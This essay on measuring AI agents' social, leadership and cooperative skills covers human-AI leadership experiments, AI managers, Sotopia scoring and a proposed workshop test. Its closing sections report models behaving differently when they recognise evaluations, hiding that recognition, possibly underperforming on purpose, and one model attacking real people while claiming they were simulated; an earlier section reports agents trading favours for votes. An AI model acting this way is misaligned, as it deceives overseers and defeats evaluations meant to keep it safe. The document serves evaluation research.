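Experiments like this are expensive because many people have to be available at once. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether language models could replace the followers. Each of 249 people led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three GPT-4o agents. About half started with the human groups and the rest with the AI groups. In the task, a hidden profile, followers held private facts and could talk only to the leader, who had to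 collect those facts and state how likely each of five answers was.

People who led human groups well usually led AI groups well too. The correlation between their scores with the two kinds of group was 0.81 after correcting for measurement error (0.67 uncorrected). Controlling for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving such puzzles alone reduced it to 0.69 (0.52 uncorrected).

Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. Leaders had a larger effect than managers did in the manager experiment, probably because all the information had to pass through the leader, who also gave the final answer. Good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth and said "we" more often, but they did not write more words. Positive language was associated with better results mainly in human groups.

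The experiment is good evidence that AI followers can help measure how well people lead, at least when the main job is drawing out information. It did not test AI leaders. An AI leader could do well with AI followers by asking each of them forty questions, but human followers might stop answering. It might also understand followers more easily if they run on the same model. Before anyone relies on AI followers to test AI leaders, researchers would need to have the same AI leaders lead both human and AI followers, as they did with human leaders.

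### AI agents in the lead

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang et al., 2024) was among the first studies to put language models in charge of teams. Teams of three agents did household tasks, such as preparing afternoon tea, in a simulated home. Without a leader, they sent repetitive messages and got in each other's way. Appointing a leader improved completion time by 9.8% for GPT-3.5 teams, 5.3% for GPT-4 teams and 9.6% for mixed teams. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which assumes that a leader can't make things worse. Three human players who led GPT-4 teams did better than GPT-4 did as leader.

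Kwak studied when direction helps teams of three agents. The software running the teams applied three rules, each based on a different theory of leadership. One rule checked each answer against a standard, another gave the agents a shared goal and different lines to explore, and the third reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed. Kwak tested each rule with three open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 36 combinations. Only two combinations did significantly better than a simple vote taken before any discussion.

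Both were on questions about social norms with Llama 4 Scout, whose first vote was right only about 43% of the time. Reopening the discussion raised this to 51.3%, while discussion without direction reached 43.3%. Kwak concludes that direction helps when the first majority is often wrong, the group is capable of finding a better answer, and ordinary discussion doesn't find it. The evidence that direction helps comes from one model and one set of questions, so Kwak presents this claim as a hypothesis. Also, no one had to be persuaded to follow the rules, which makes them closer to scheduling than to leading.

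In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) proposed building a "Manager Agent" as a research challenge. The agent would break a goal into tasks, assign them to people and AI agents, monitor progress, change the plan when necessary and keep the client informed. These duties do not include settling conflicts or keeping team members motivated.

Masters and colleagues tested GPT-5-based managers on 20 simulated projects, such as a marketing campaign. Some managers worked step by step and could intervene throughout. Others assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone.

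| Score from 0 to 1 | Step by step | Everything assigned at the start | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Constraints respected | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Step-by-step managers followed more of the rules but often left projects stalled on an unfinished earlier task. The limit of 100 actions per manager may also have ended some projects early. Still, a manager that intervened more achieved less of what the client wanted, so a test that counted interventions as leadership would have ranked these managers in the reverse order of how well they met the client's goals.

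Unlike the workers in these projects, those in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had a strong reason to hold back. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and faced the same dilemma as with the workshop's maintenance, because each token put into a common pool returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.32 to its owner. A manager could see who had contributed and spend tokens to reward or punish agents.

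Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in every case with one. But in this comparison, only the groups with managers could talk. In another experiment, where groups could talk but had no manager, Grok 3 contributed in 95% of cases. Qwen Plus contributed in 62% of cases under those conditions and in 56% to 76% with a manager. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from communication.

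The study's best evidence of a leader effect comes from groups in which one model managed four workers running another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers always contributed, but they gave about 20 tokens each under a Claude or Grok manager and only 10 under a Qwen manager. Qwen workers contributed in 91% to 95% of cases whether Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managed them. So the manager affected how much willing workers gave more than whether reluctant ones contributed. Each set-up had only five runs and no estimate of uncertainty.

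AI leaders may also improve with training. In *How to Train a Leader* (2025), an untrained model struggled to improve on its team members' individual answers by combining them. After training for the role, it matched or beat every member in nearly all categories.

### Whether a test should reward taking charge

Two results support rewarding agents that take the initiative. When Cursor's programming agents had equal status, none took on the hard problems. In the maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues, one clear opening message helped two weaker agents finish. An agent that always waited for instructions would have been little use in either group.

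However, people who want to lead are not always good at it. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues gave the manager's job to those who wanted it most in half of their sessions and assigned it by lottery in the other half. Average pay was the same for managers and workers. Groups with self-promoted managers scored 0.1 standard deviations lower than those with managers chosen by lottery, apparently in part because the self-promoted managers overestimated their social skills. Overconfident people were also more willing to lead in the experiment with AI followers.

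Rewarding agents for getting the top job could also encourage them to campaign for it. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, agents elected a manager every five rounds. Two of the six models privately offered favours for votes when the post carried no salary, and five did when it paid five tokens a round. The parties kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

The two sides can partly agree if the score depends on what the group gains, but the gain depends on which alternative A's leadership is compared with. Suppose the workshop would score 55 on a job with no leader, 60 with A leading and 70 with C leading. If A takes charge, the group scores 5 points more than it would with no leader but 10 fewer than it would under C. A deserves credit for stepping forward only if C is unavailable or unwilling, or if A had no way of knowing that C would do better.

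Following also takes skill. A good follower does its agreed part, tells the leader what the leader doesn't know and objects to mistaken instructions. Objections help only if the follower is right often enough to justify the interruptions. When Guo and colleagues told team members that they could correct the leader, GPT-4 teams became somewhat faster and GPT-3.5 teams somewhat slower, though neither change was statistically significant.

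Researchers can measure a follower's effect the same way as a leader's, by moving the follower between random groups. In the 2024 manager experiment, a good manager was almost twice as valuable as a good worker. An agent can also be better at one role than the other. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, GPT-4o nearly always contributed but ranked fifth of six as a manager. Grok 3 ranked near the top as a manager, although it rarely contributed without a manager or communication. Every member of a group ran on the same model, so these rankings partly reflect the workers.

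A leader also needs to recognise when someone else should take over. For example, A might organise the week's timetable well but should let C lead once the machine is in pieces. When Guo and colleagues let teams of GPT-4 agents elect leaders, the teams held a new election about every nine steps, and agents often voted for a teammate rather than themselves. One agent backed a teammate because it had found an item they needed, though most votes had no clear reason. These teams were faster than teams with a fixed leader, but they exchanged many more messages.

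In Seyedin and colleagues' game, by contrast, groups of identical models re-elected their first manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48. Managers could vote for themselves, and the other votes were usually split among several challengers. Keeping the best available manager is not a fault, so turnover alone is a poor measure of willingness to yield.

### Whether members accept an AI's authority

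People may not treat an AI manager as a leader. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs's shop in San Francisco. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. A worker quoted in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* called the AI supervisor "a damn near non-entity".

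This case shows why an agent's power to hire and recommend dismissal is weak evidence that it can lead. Staff had little reason to take the attendance policy seriously when the agent that wrote it had forgotten it. However, the evidence comes from one shop and one worker's opinion, and human managers also have employees who come late.

Members' ratings of a leader are useful for measuring acceptance but can be misleading about how well someone leads. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), teams of three worked under a human or AI manager who gave one member an award. Winners rated their managers as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy. Members who did not win judged female managers more harshly, especially female AI managers. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the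 researchers secretly chose the winner at random, so the award reflected nothing about the manager's judgment.

AI followers may have the opposite fault of being too obedient. Guo and colleagues observe that language models tend to comply with any instruction, so an AI leader can lead them without earning their obedience.

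## Designing and scoring a social scenario

Adams and colleagues invited other researchers to suggest social scenarios, but most tests published since then cover only one competency each. An agent could do well on each of them and still be a poor colleague, for example by negotiating a fair rota and then forgetting it during a quarrel about a licence. A test of these competencies together needs a broad enough list of abilities, a setting in which other agents affect the outcome, and a score that one agent can't raise just by keeping another away from a shared machine.

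### Social ability in recent frameworks

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues lists ten faculties that an AGI should have. One of them, social cognition, consists of social perception (such as reading faces and tone of voice), theory of mind and social skills. The social skills it names are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, but not goal adoption, joint decision making, group organisation or leadership. Persuasion is part of leadership, but a leader also has to choose a good plan and notice which group members haven't heard about it.

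The framework also includes no tests of its own. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in existing tests of social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of social cognition and four other poorly covered faculties.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that includes even less about social ability. Its ten components are based on a standard psychological model of human abilities, and theory of mind appears only as one part of reasoning.

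The OECD rates AI's social interaction separately, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that AI can replicate every aspect of the human ability. Its experts put the best systems of November 2024 at level 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached that level because of its strong social memory, although it had no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO also reached level 2, with a body and basic perception but much weaker problem solving. The shared rating is therefore little help in deciding which of the two would be a better colleague.

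The rating is also two years old, so it does not cover the agents of 2026. In its next edition, the OECD plans to cover agents released in 2025. Meanwhile, the OECD (2026) has mapped the indicators to occupations to estimate which jobs are exposed to AI.

### Conditions for a social test

Putting several agents in one setting does not make a test social. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, describe two agents that solve separate mazes and each receive the average of their results as a reward. Each agent's reward depends on the other's result, but neither can influence what the other does.

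They define social intelligence as an agent's expected performance across many settings with many different partners. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is

Υ = Σ w(μ) w(i) w(l) R(μ, i, l).

Here μ is a setting, i is the position the agent takes in it, l is the line-up of other agents, and R is the agent's average reward. The weights w set how much each setting, position and line-up counts. The sum covers all combinations, and a test samples some of them. No choice of weights is neutral, because whoever sets them decides which partners and situations matter.

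They then list criteria for a good test. The table applies the main ones to the workshop.

| Criterion | Meaning | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Action dependency | The agent acts differently with different partners | A changes its plans when a more punctual B arrives |
| Reward dependency | Its results differ with different partners | A's order is late if C is slow |
| Competition or cooperation | Whether the agents' rewards fall or rise together, from −1 to 1 | Near −1 for dividing machine time, 1 for the licence |
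| Anticipation | Predicting others pays | A gains by knowing when B will want the machine |
| Discrimination | Different agents get different scores | A task that every agent passes is no use |
| Grading | The scores put agents in a consistent order | No cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X |
| Symmetry | The result doesn't depend on the agent's position | Fails, because only C can do the repair |
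| Validity | The test covers the whole ability and nothing else | Skill at repairing machines should not affect the score |
| Reliability | The result is close to the true value | One lucky week should not decide the score |
| Efficiency | Reliability for the time spent | A month of waiting for parts teaches the tester little |

If A's log looks the same whoever B is, the cause may be the scenario or A itself. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore average action dependency over a set of tested agents. If none of them acts differently when its partner changes, the scenario is probably the cause. Testing the agent in all three positions is a simple remedy for the workshop's lack of symmetry.

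Anticipation is harder to measure. For cooperation, they compare what two agents earn together with what each earns when a random agent takes the other's place. Suppose A and C each earn 0.6 together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.2 with a random partner. The benefit is

(0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2) / 4 = 0.2.

But a random mechanic also performs badly, so the result would be positive even if A never tried to predict C. It is therefore only a rough sign of anticipation.

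The definition also covers only performance. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo deliberately exclude traits such as generosity, because an agent can be very sociable and achieve nothing. Agent A could therefore score very well by exploiting B and C. A tester who objects to this would have to measure more than A's reward.

### Sotopia's seven scores

The best-known attempt to measure more is *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated social world. Each episode gives two characters a shared situation and private goals. For example, one wants to buy a chair for $80 and the other wants to sell it for $90. The agents playing them can speak, gesture, act or leave. The original version has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which the researchers combined into 450 tasks.

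A judge scores each agent on seven dimensions. The last column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores for characters played by language models, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Dimension | Range | The highest score means that the agent | GPT-4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Fully achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gained money or other material advantages | 0.62 |
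| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Improved its relationship with the other | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Learned something new and important | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Broke no norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Revealed nothing it wanted to hide | 0.22 |

Later projects kept these dimensions. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used them for agents that learn from interaction, and *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) used them as the default in a system for larger, customised simulations. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (August 2026) still relies mainly on goal completion and the overall score, which is the mean of all seven dimensions.

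That mean has several weaknesses. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, averaged 9.28 for believability, which made up 40% of its total across the seven dimensions. Believability matters if the aim is to simulate people, but A doesn't need to sound like a person to share a workshop. Gains on one dimension can also offset losses on another. If an agent gains five points for its goal by leaking a secret and loses five for the leak, its overall score doesn't change.

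The range of the mean score also differs between papers. The original paper scores financial benefits from −5 to 5, so the mean can run from −4.3 to 5.7. *Enhancing Social Intelligence* and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) both give the financial range as 0 to 10, which changes the limits of the mean to −3.6 and 6.4. If they scored episodes that way, their overall results are not directly comparable with the original ones.

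### How far to trust a model as judge

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters on 200 episodes. GPT-4 was a fairly good judge of whether an agent achieved its goal, both for models (0.71) and for people (0.78). On most other dimensions, it agreed less with the raters when people played the characters. When it disagreed with the raters, it usually gave a higher score, and on secrets and social rules its scores were often above the whole range of human ratings.

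The judge was therefore least reliable on the dimensions meant to catch misconduct. This may be partly because serious breaches were rare, so nearly all the scores were close to zero, and correlations tend to be low when scores hardly vary. The human raters also agreed with each other only moderately. Current models are probably better judges than GPT-4 was in 2023, but a tester would need to check this against human ratings for each dimension.

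Kohli found that models often make the same mistakes, so a panel of several models helps less than it seems to. A better remedy is to reduce the number of judgments needed. In the workshop scenario, the tester knows who holds which parts, what each agent owes and what each hour on the machine is worth, so a program can check from the record whether C got the parts on Tuesday. Judges are still needed for questions such as whether a message was a threat, and human raters should check a sample of those verdicts.

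### Partners the agent has never met

Suppose an agent scores 90 when B and C are copies of it, 60 with one set of strangers and 40 with another. Its average with strangers is 50, so the score with copies overstates its ability to work with strangers by 40 points. Copies tend to share habits. If each takes the early slot on odd dates, they will never clash, although none has learned to arrange a timetable. A stranger who also likes early mornings would reveal this. Copies can also share a bad habit, as when two copies of Grok 3 misread each other's coordinates, so a low score with copies does not rule out good results with strangers.

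Held-out partners, whom the agent has never met, remove this advantage. Language models are rarely fully separate from one another, because most have learned from similar text. The tester can at least use models, instructions and people that played no part in the agent's development.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend a wide range of partners, including random agents, agents with fixed rules, agents that learn, and people. The mixture can decide who comes out ahead:

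| | With stranger 1 | With stranger 2 | Equal weights | 80% weight on stranger 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 60 | 40 | 50 | 56 |
| Agent Y | 50 | 55 | 52.5 | 51 |

Two strangers are also far too few. With results as far apart as 60 and 40, the average is almost useless for predicting how the agent would do with a third. Ten partners with a similar spread would give a 95% confidence interval of about 10 points either side of the average. Repeating the test with the same two strangers would only measure more precisely how the agent performs with those two.

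Weak partners can lower a good agent's score. In one Sotopia episode, two characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. GPT-4's character pointed out that the other, played by Llama-2, hadn't answered the question, but the other kept ignoring it, and both failed. To score an agent fairly, testers should compare it with others that had the same partners.

### Information, length, human baselines and hidden items

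In Sotopia, how much characters see of each other's profiles depends on their relationship. Strangers see nothing, acquaintances see basics such as name and occupation, and friends, partners and relatives see everything except secrets. Nobody sees another character's goal. The workshop also needs a fact sheet listing what each party knows, stating for example that B doesn't know that A holds the parts. Without one, the tester can't tell whether A failed to share a fact or never had it.

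The length of a test limits what it can measure. Zhou and colleagues stopped episodes after 20 turns because people could usually finish the tasks by then. An agent can sell a chair in that time, but the episode is too short to show whether the buyer would deal with the seller again. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) extends the test over many interactions and concentrates on believability and goal completion. The workshop should run for several weeks, so that promises fall due and reputations can affect later dealings. To keep agents from free-riding at the end, the tester can hide the last day by ending the run at random. If each week has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the average run lasts ten weeks.

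Burnell and colleagues propose using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms. In the workshop, the results might show that an agent negotiates better than 80% of people but organises a group better than only 30%, a weakness that an average of the two scores would hide.

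How the tester selects the tasks matters as much as who takes part. On 20 Sotopia tasks that the researchers picked because they were the hardest for GPT-4, people playing with people scored 6.15 for goal completion, compared with 4.85 for GPT-4 playing with people. Picking the tasks this way exaggerates the human advantage. GPT-4 sometimes opened with the exact price it hoped to pay, so any concession took it over its target. The participants weren't told whether their partner was a person, but they may have guessed from the length of the messages, since GPT-4 wrote 45.5 words per turn and people wrote 16.8.

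Test items should be hidden because developers can tune an agent to a public test, even unintentionally. *Adaptive Social Learning* lists three earlier projects that tested their methods only on Sotopia and its difficult subset. Burnell and colleagues recommend private items, a variety of formats and an independent audit of the tasks and results. In a social test, the partners and events should also be private. For example, if an agent has practised dealing with a cracked frame, the test should use a different problem, such as a stolen van.

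### The agent's share of the team's result

An agent's contribution to a team result can be measured by replacing the agent with a standard substitute and keeping everything else unchanged. If the workshop averages 70 points with A and 55 with the substitute, A's contribution is 15 points. This extends the leader effect to any member of a group. Estimating both averages requires repeated runs. If each has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of about 4.2 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 23.

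As with leadership, A's contribution depends on the substitute it is compared with. If a substitute would bring the workshop to 74, A's contribution would be −4, so a tester has to name the substitute and use the same one for every agent.

Substitution can also miss contributions that overlap. Suppose the licence needs only two of the three signatures, and all three agents sign. Replacing any one of them with an agent that never signs still leaves two signatures, so each appears to have contributed nothing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by adding the agents one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each adds. The second to sign always completes the licence, and each agent comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. The method requires a result for every possible subset of the group, so the number of results needed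 doubles with each added agent.

Neither figure shows how A's presence affected each of the other agents. A might add 15 points to the total by gaining 35 and lowering B and C's combined score by 20. The tester should record each agent's result as well as the total.

### A bundle of narrow programs

If the tasks are a finite, known list, a developer could pass such a test with a "big switch statement", a program that picks a ready-made routine for each task. The 2012 roadmap anticipated this objection. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo raise a similar worry about validity, using the example of Deep Blue, a computer that played chess superbly but could do nothing else.

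Hiding items and running the tasks together both make the trick harder. In the workshop, a request for the van may be part of a negotiation, a test of whether A will help, and a way for B to find out when A will be away. A switch would have to work out which of these is happening, and that is a large part of social skill. If a bundle of programs could handle new partners, new events and new combinations of them, it would no longer make much sense to call it narrow. But a test can only sample such combinations, so a pass is evidence of general ability, not proof.

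### Social skill or general reasoning

Another objection is that a social test may measure only how well an agent reasons. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave open how far social and general intelligence can be separated, and want to exclude tasks for which general intelligence is enough. A tester can do something similar with a control version that keeps the problem but removes the interaction. For example, A could draw up the timetable once from a full list of everybody's needs, and once after finding out those needs from B and C.

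| | Given everyone's needs | Has to find them out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Agent Y | 70 | 60 | 10 |

X makes better timetables alone, but Y is better at working with other people to make one. GPT-4.1 showed a gap like X's between individual and group performance in the hidden-profile experiments, and Weidmann, Xu and Deming's results suggest that leading people well takes more than fluid intelligence and skill at puzzles.

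This doesn't prove that social skill is a separate faculty, because the loss might come from poor memory for what B said on Monday. But a test of whether an AI system can do most paid work doesn't have to identify the cause, since an employer who takes on X will have bad timetables either way.

### Ability and willingness

An agent may fail a social test because it can't do something or because it tends not to. Burnell and colleagues distinguish capabilities from propensities (what a system tends to do), and leave propensities out of their taxonomy. The two are hard to tell apart in a social scenario. If an agent never bluffs in a negotiation, it may be honest or it may be unable to bluff. Their framework counts deception as an ability, though they acknowledge that it could be considered harmful. The agent's owner may well prefer one that scores zero on deception.

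The remedy is to run the scenario under more than one set of instructions. Ordinary instructions show what A does by default, while stating the goal outright, as Huynh and colleagues did, shows what A can do when asked. If A shares its private facts only when told to, it is able to share them but doesn't do so by default, which a developer can probably fix more easily than a lack of ability. If A still doesn't share them, it is more likely to lack the ability, although it may also be refusing.

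### Agents that notice the test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would at work, but many models now recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

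Reading what a model writes while it reasons is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has noticed, and may be getting worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

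Noticing a test matters most if it changes what the agent does. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of its automated audits, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a tester needs to know both to correct a score. Awareness of a test may also lower a score, since Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a warning from Anthropic that models could deliberately underperform.

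A social scenario is especially easy to recognise as a test. Sotopia openly asks models to play a character, and a scenario in which three agents called A, B and C have one machine between them is clearly an exercise. An agent that believes B is imaginary has less reason to treat B well.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. During a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important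 evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the agent can recognise the test, since it may be behaving well because it is being watched. A tester can measure part of this effect by varying what the agent has reason to believe. If A keeps 95% of its promises when told that this is a test and 80% when the same events appear in what looks like ordinary work, the tester should report the 15-point difference with the score. Ordinary-looking work can come from real records, as in Lim and Neo's continued coding sessions. The comparison fails if the agent recognises both versions as tests, so the tester should also check how it behaves once it is in use.

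### A score sheet for the workshop

In the full test, A works with at least ten different groups of unfamiliar partners, some of them human, and takes each of the three positions in turn. The tester sets the length of each run at random and repeats the runs with a standard substitute in A's place. The tester scores each row of the sheet separately, with a margin of error, and doesn't add the rows together, so good negotiation can't offset a broken promise.

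| What to score | What happens in the workshop | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Social setup | A arrives and can ask questions and read the rules | Share of dependences, roles and commitments that A identifies correctly |
| Others' mental states | C finishes the repair while B is out | Whether A's plans allow for B not knowing |
| Effects on A's own goals | B asks for three hours when A can spare one | Whether A checks its promises before answering, and whether its order is on time |
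| Goal adoption | B hints that the van needs loading, then B's customer cancels | Useful help given, steps B would not have allowed, and time taken to stop after the news |
| Collaboration | A finds a crack in the machine's frame | Hours until B and C know, and share of A's reports that are true |
| Competition and exploitation | Maintenance with generous, conditional and free-riding partners | A's gain, and each partner's gain or loss compared with the substitute |
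| Negotiation | A and B divide a week of the machine and the van | Each side's gain over no deal, the total out of 140, and any lies |
| Joint decisions | The three choose a supplier, and each has private facts | Share of its facts that A discloses, and whether it changes its mind for evidence or for a majority |
| Group organisation | A divisible job gives way to one that suits a single agent | Duplicated work, and time until the group changes its arrangements |
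| Leadership and following | A leads some random groups and follows in others | Group result compared with the prediction, and whether A lets C lead the repair |
| Breaches | Any time | Number of broken promises, lies and threats, whatever else A achieves |
| Contribution | All runs | Workshop's result with A minus its result with the substitute |
| Partners | All runs | Average with strangers, worst result with strangers, and result with copies |
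| Human comparison | People take A's place under the same conditions | Percentage of people A outperforms on each row |
| Willingness | Ordinary instructions, then the goal stated outright | Both results, side by side |
| Test awareness | An announced test, then the same events as ordinary work | Difference between the two results |
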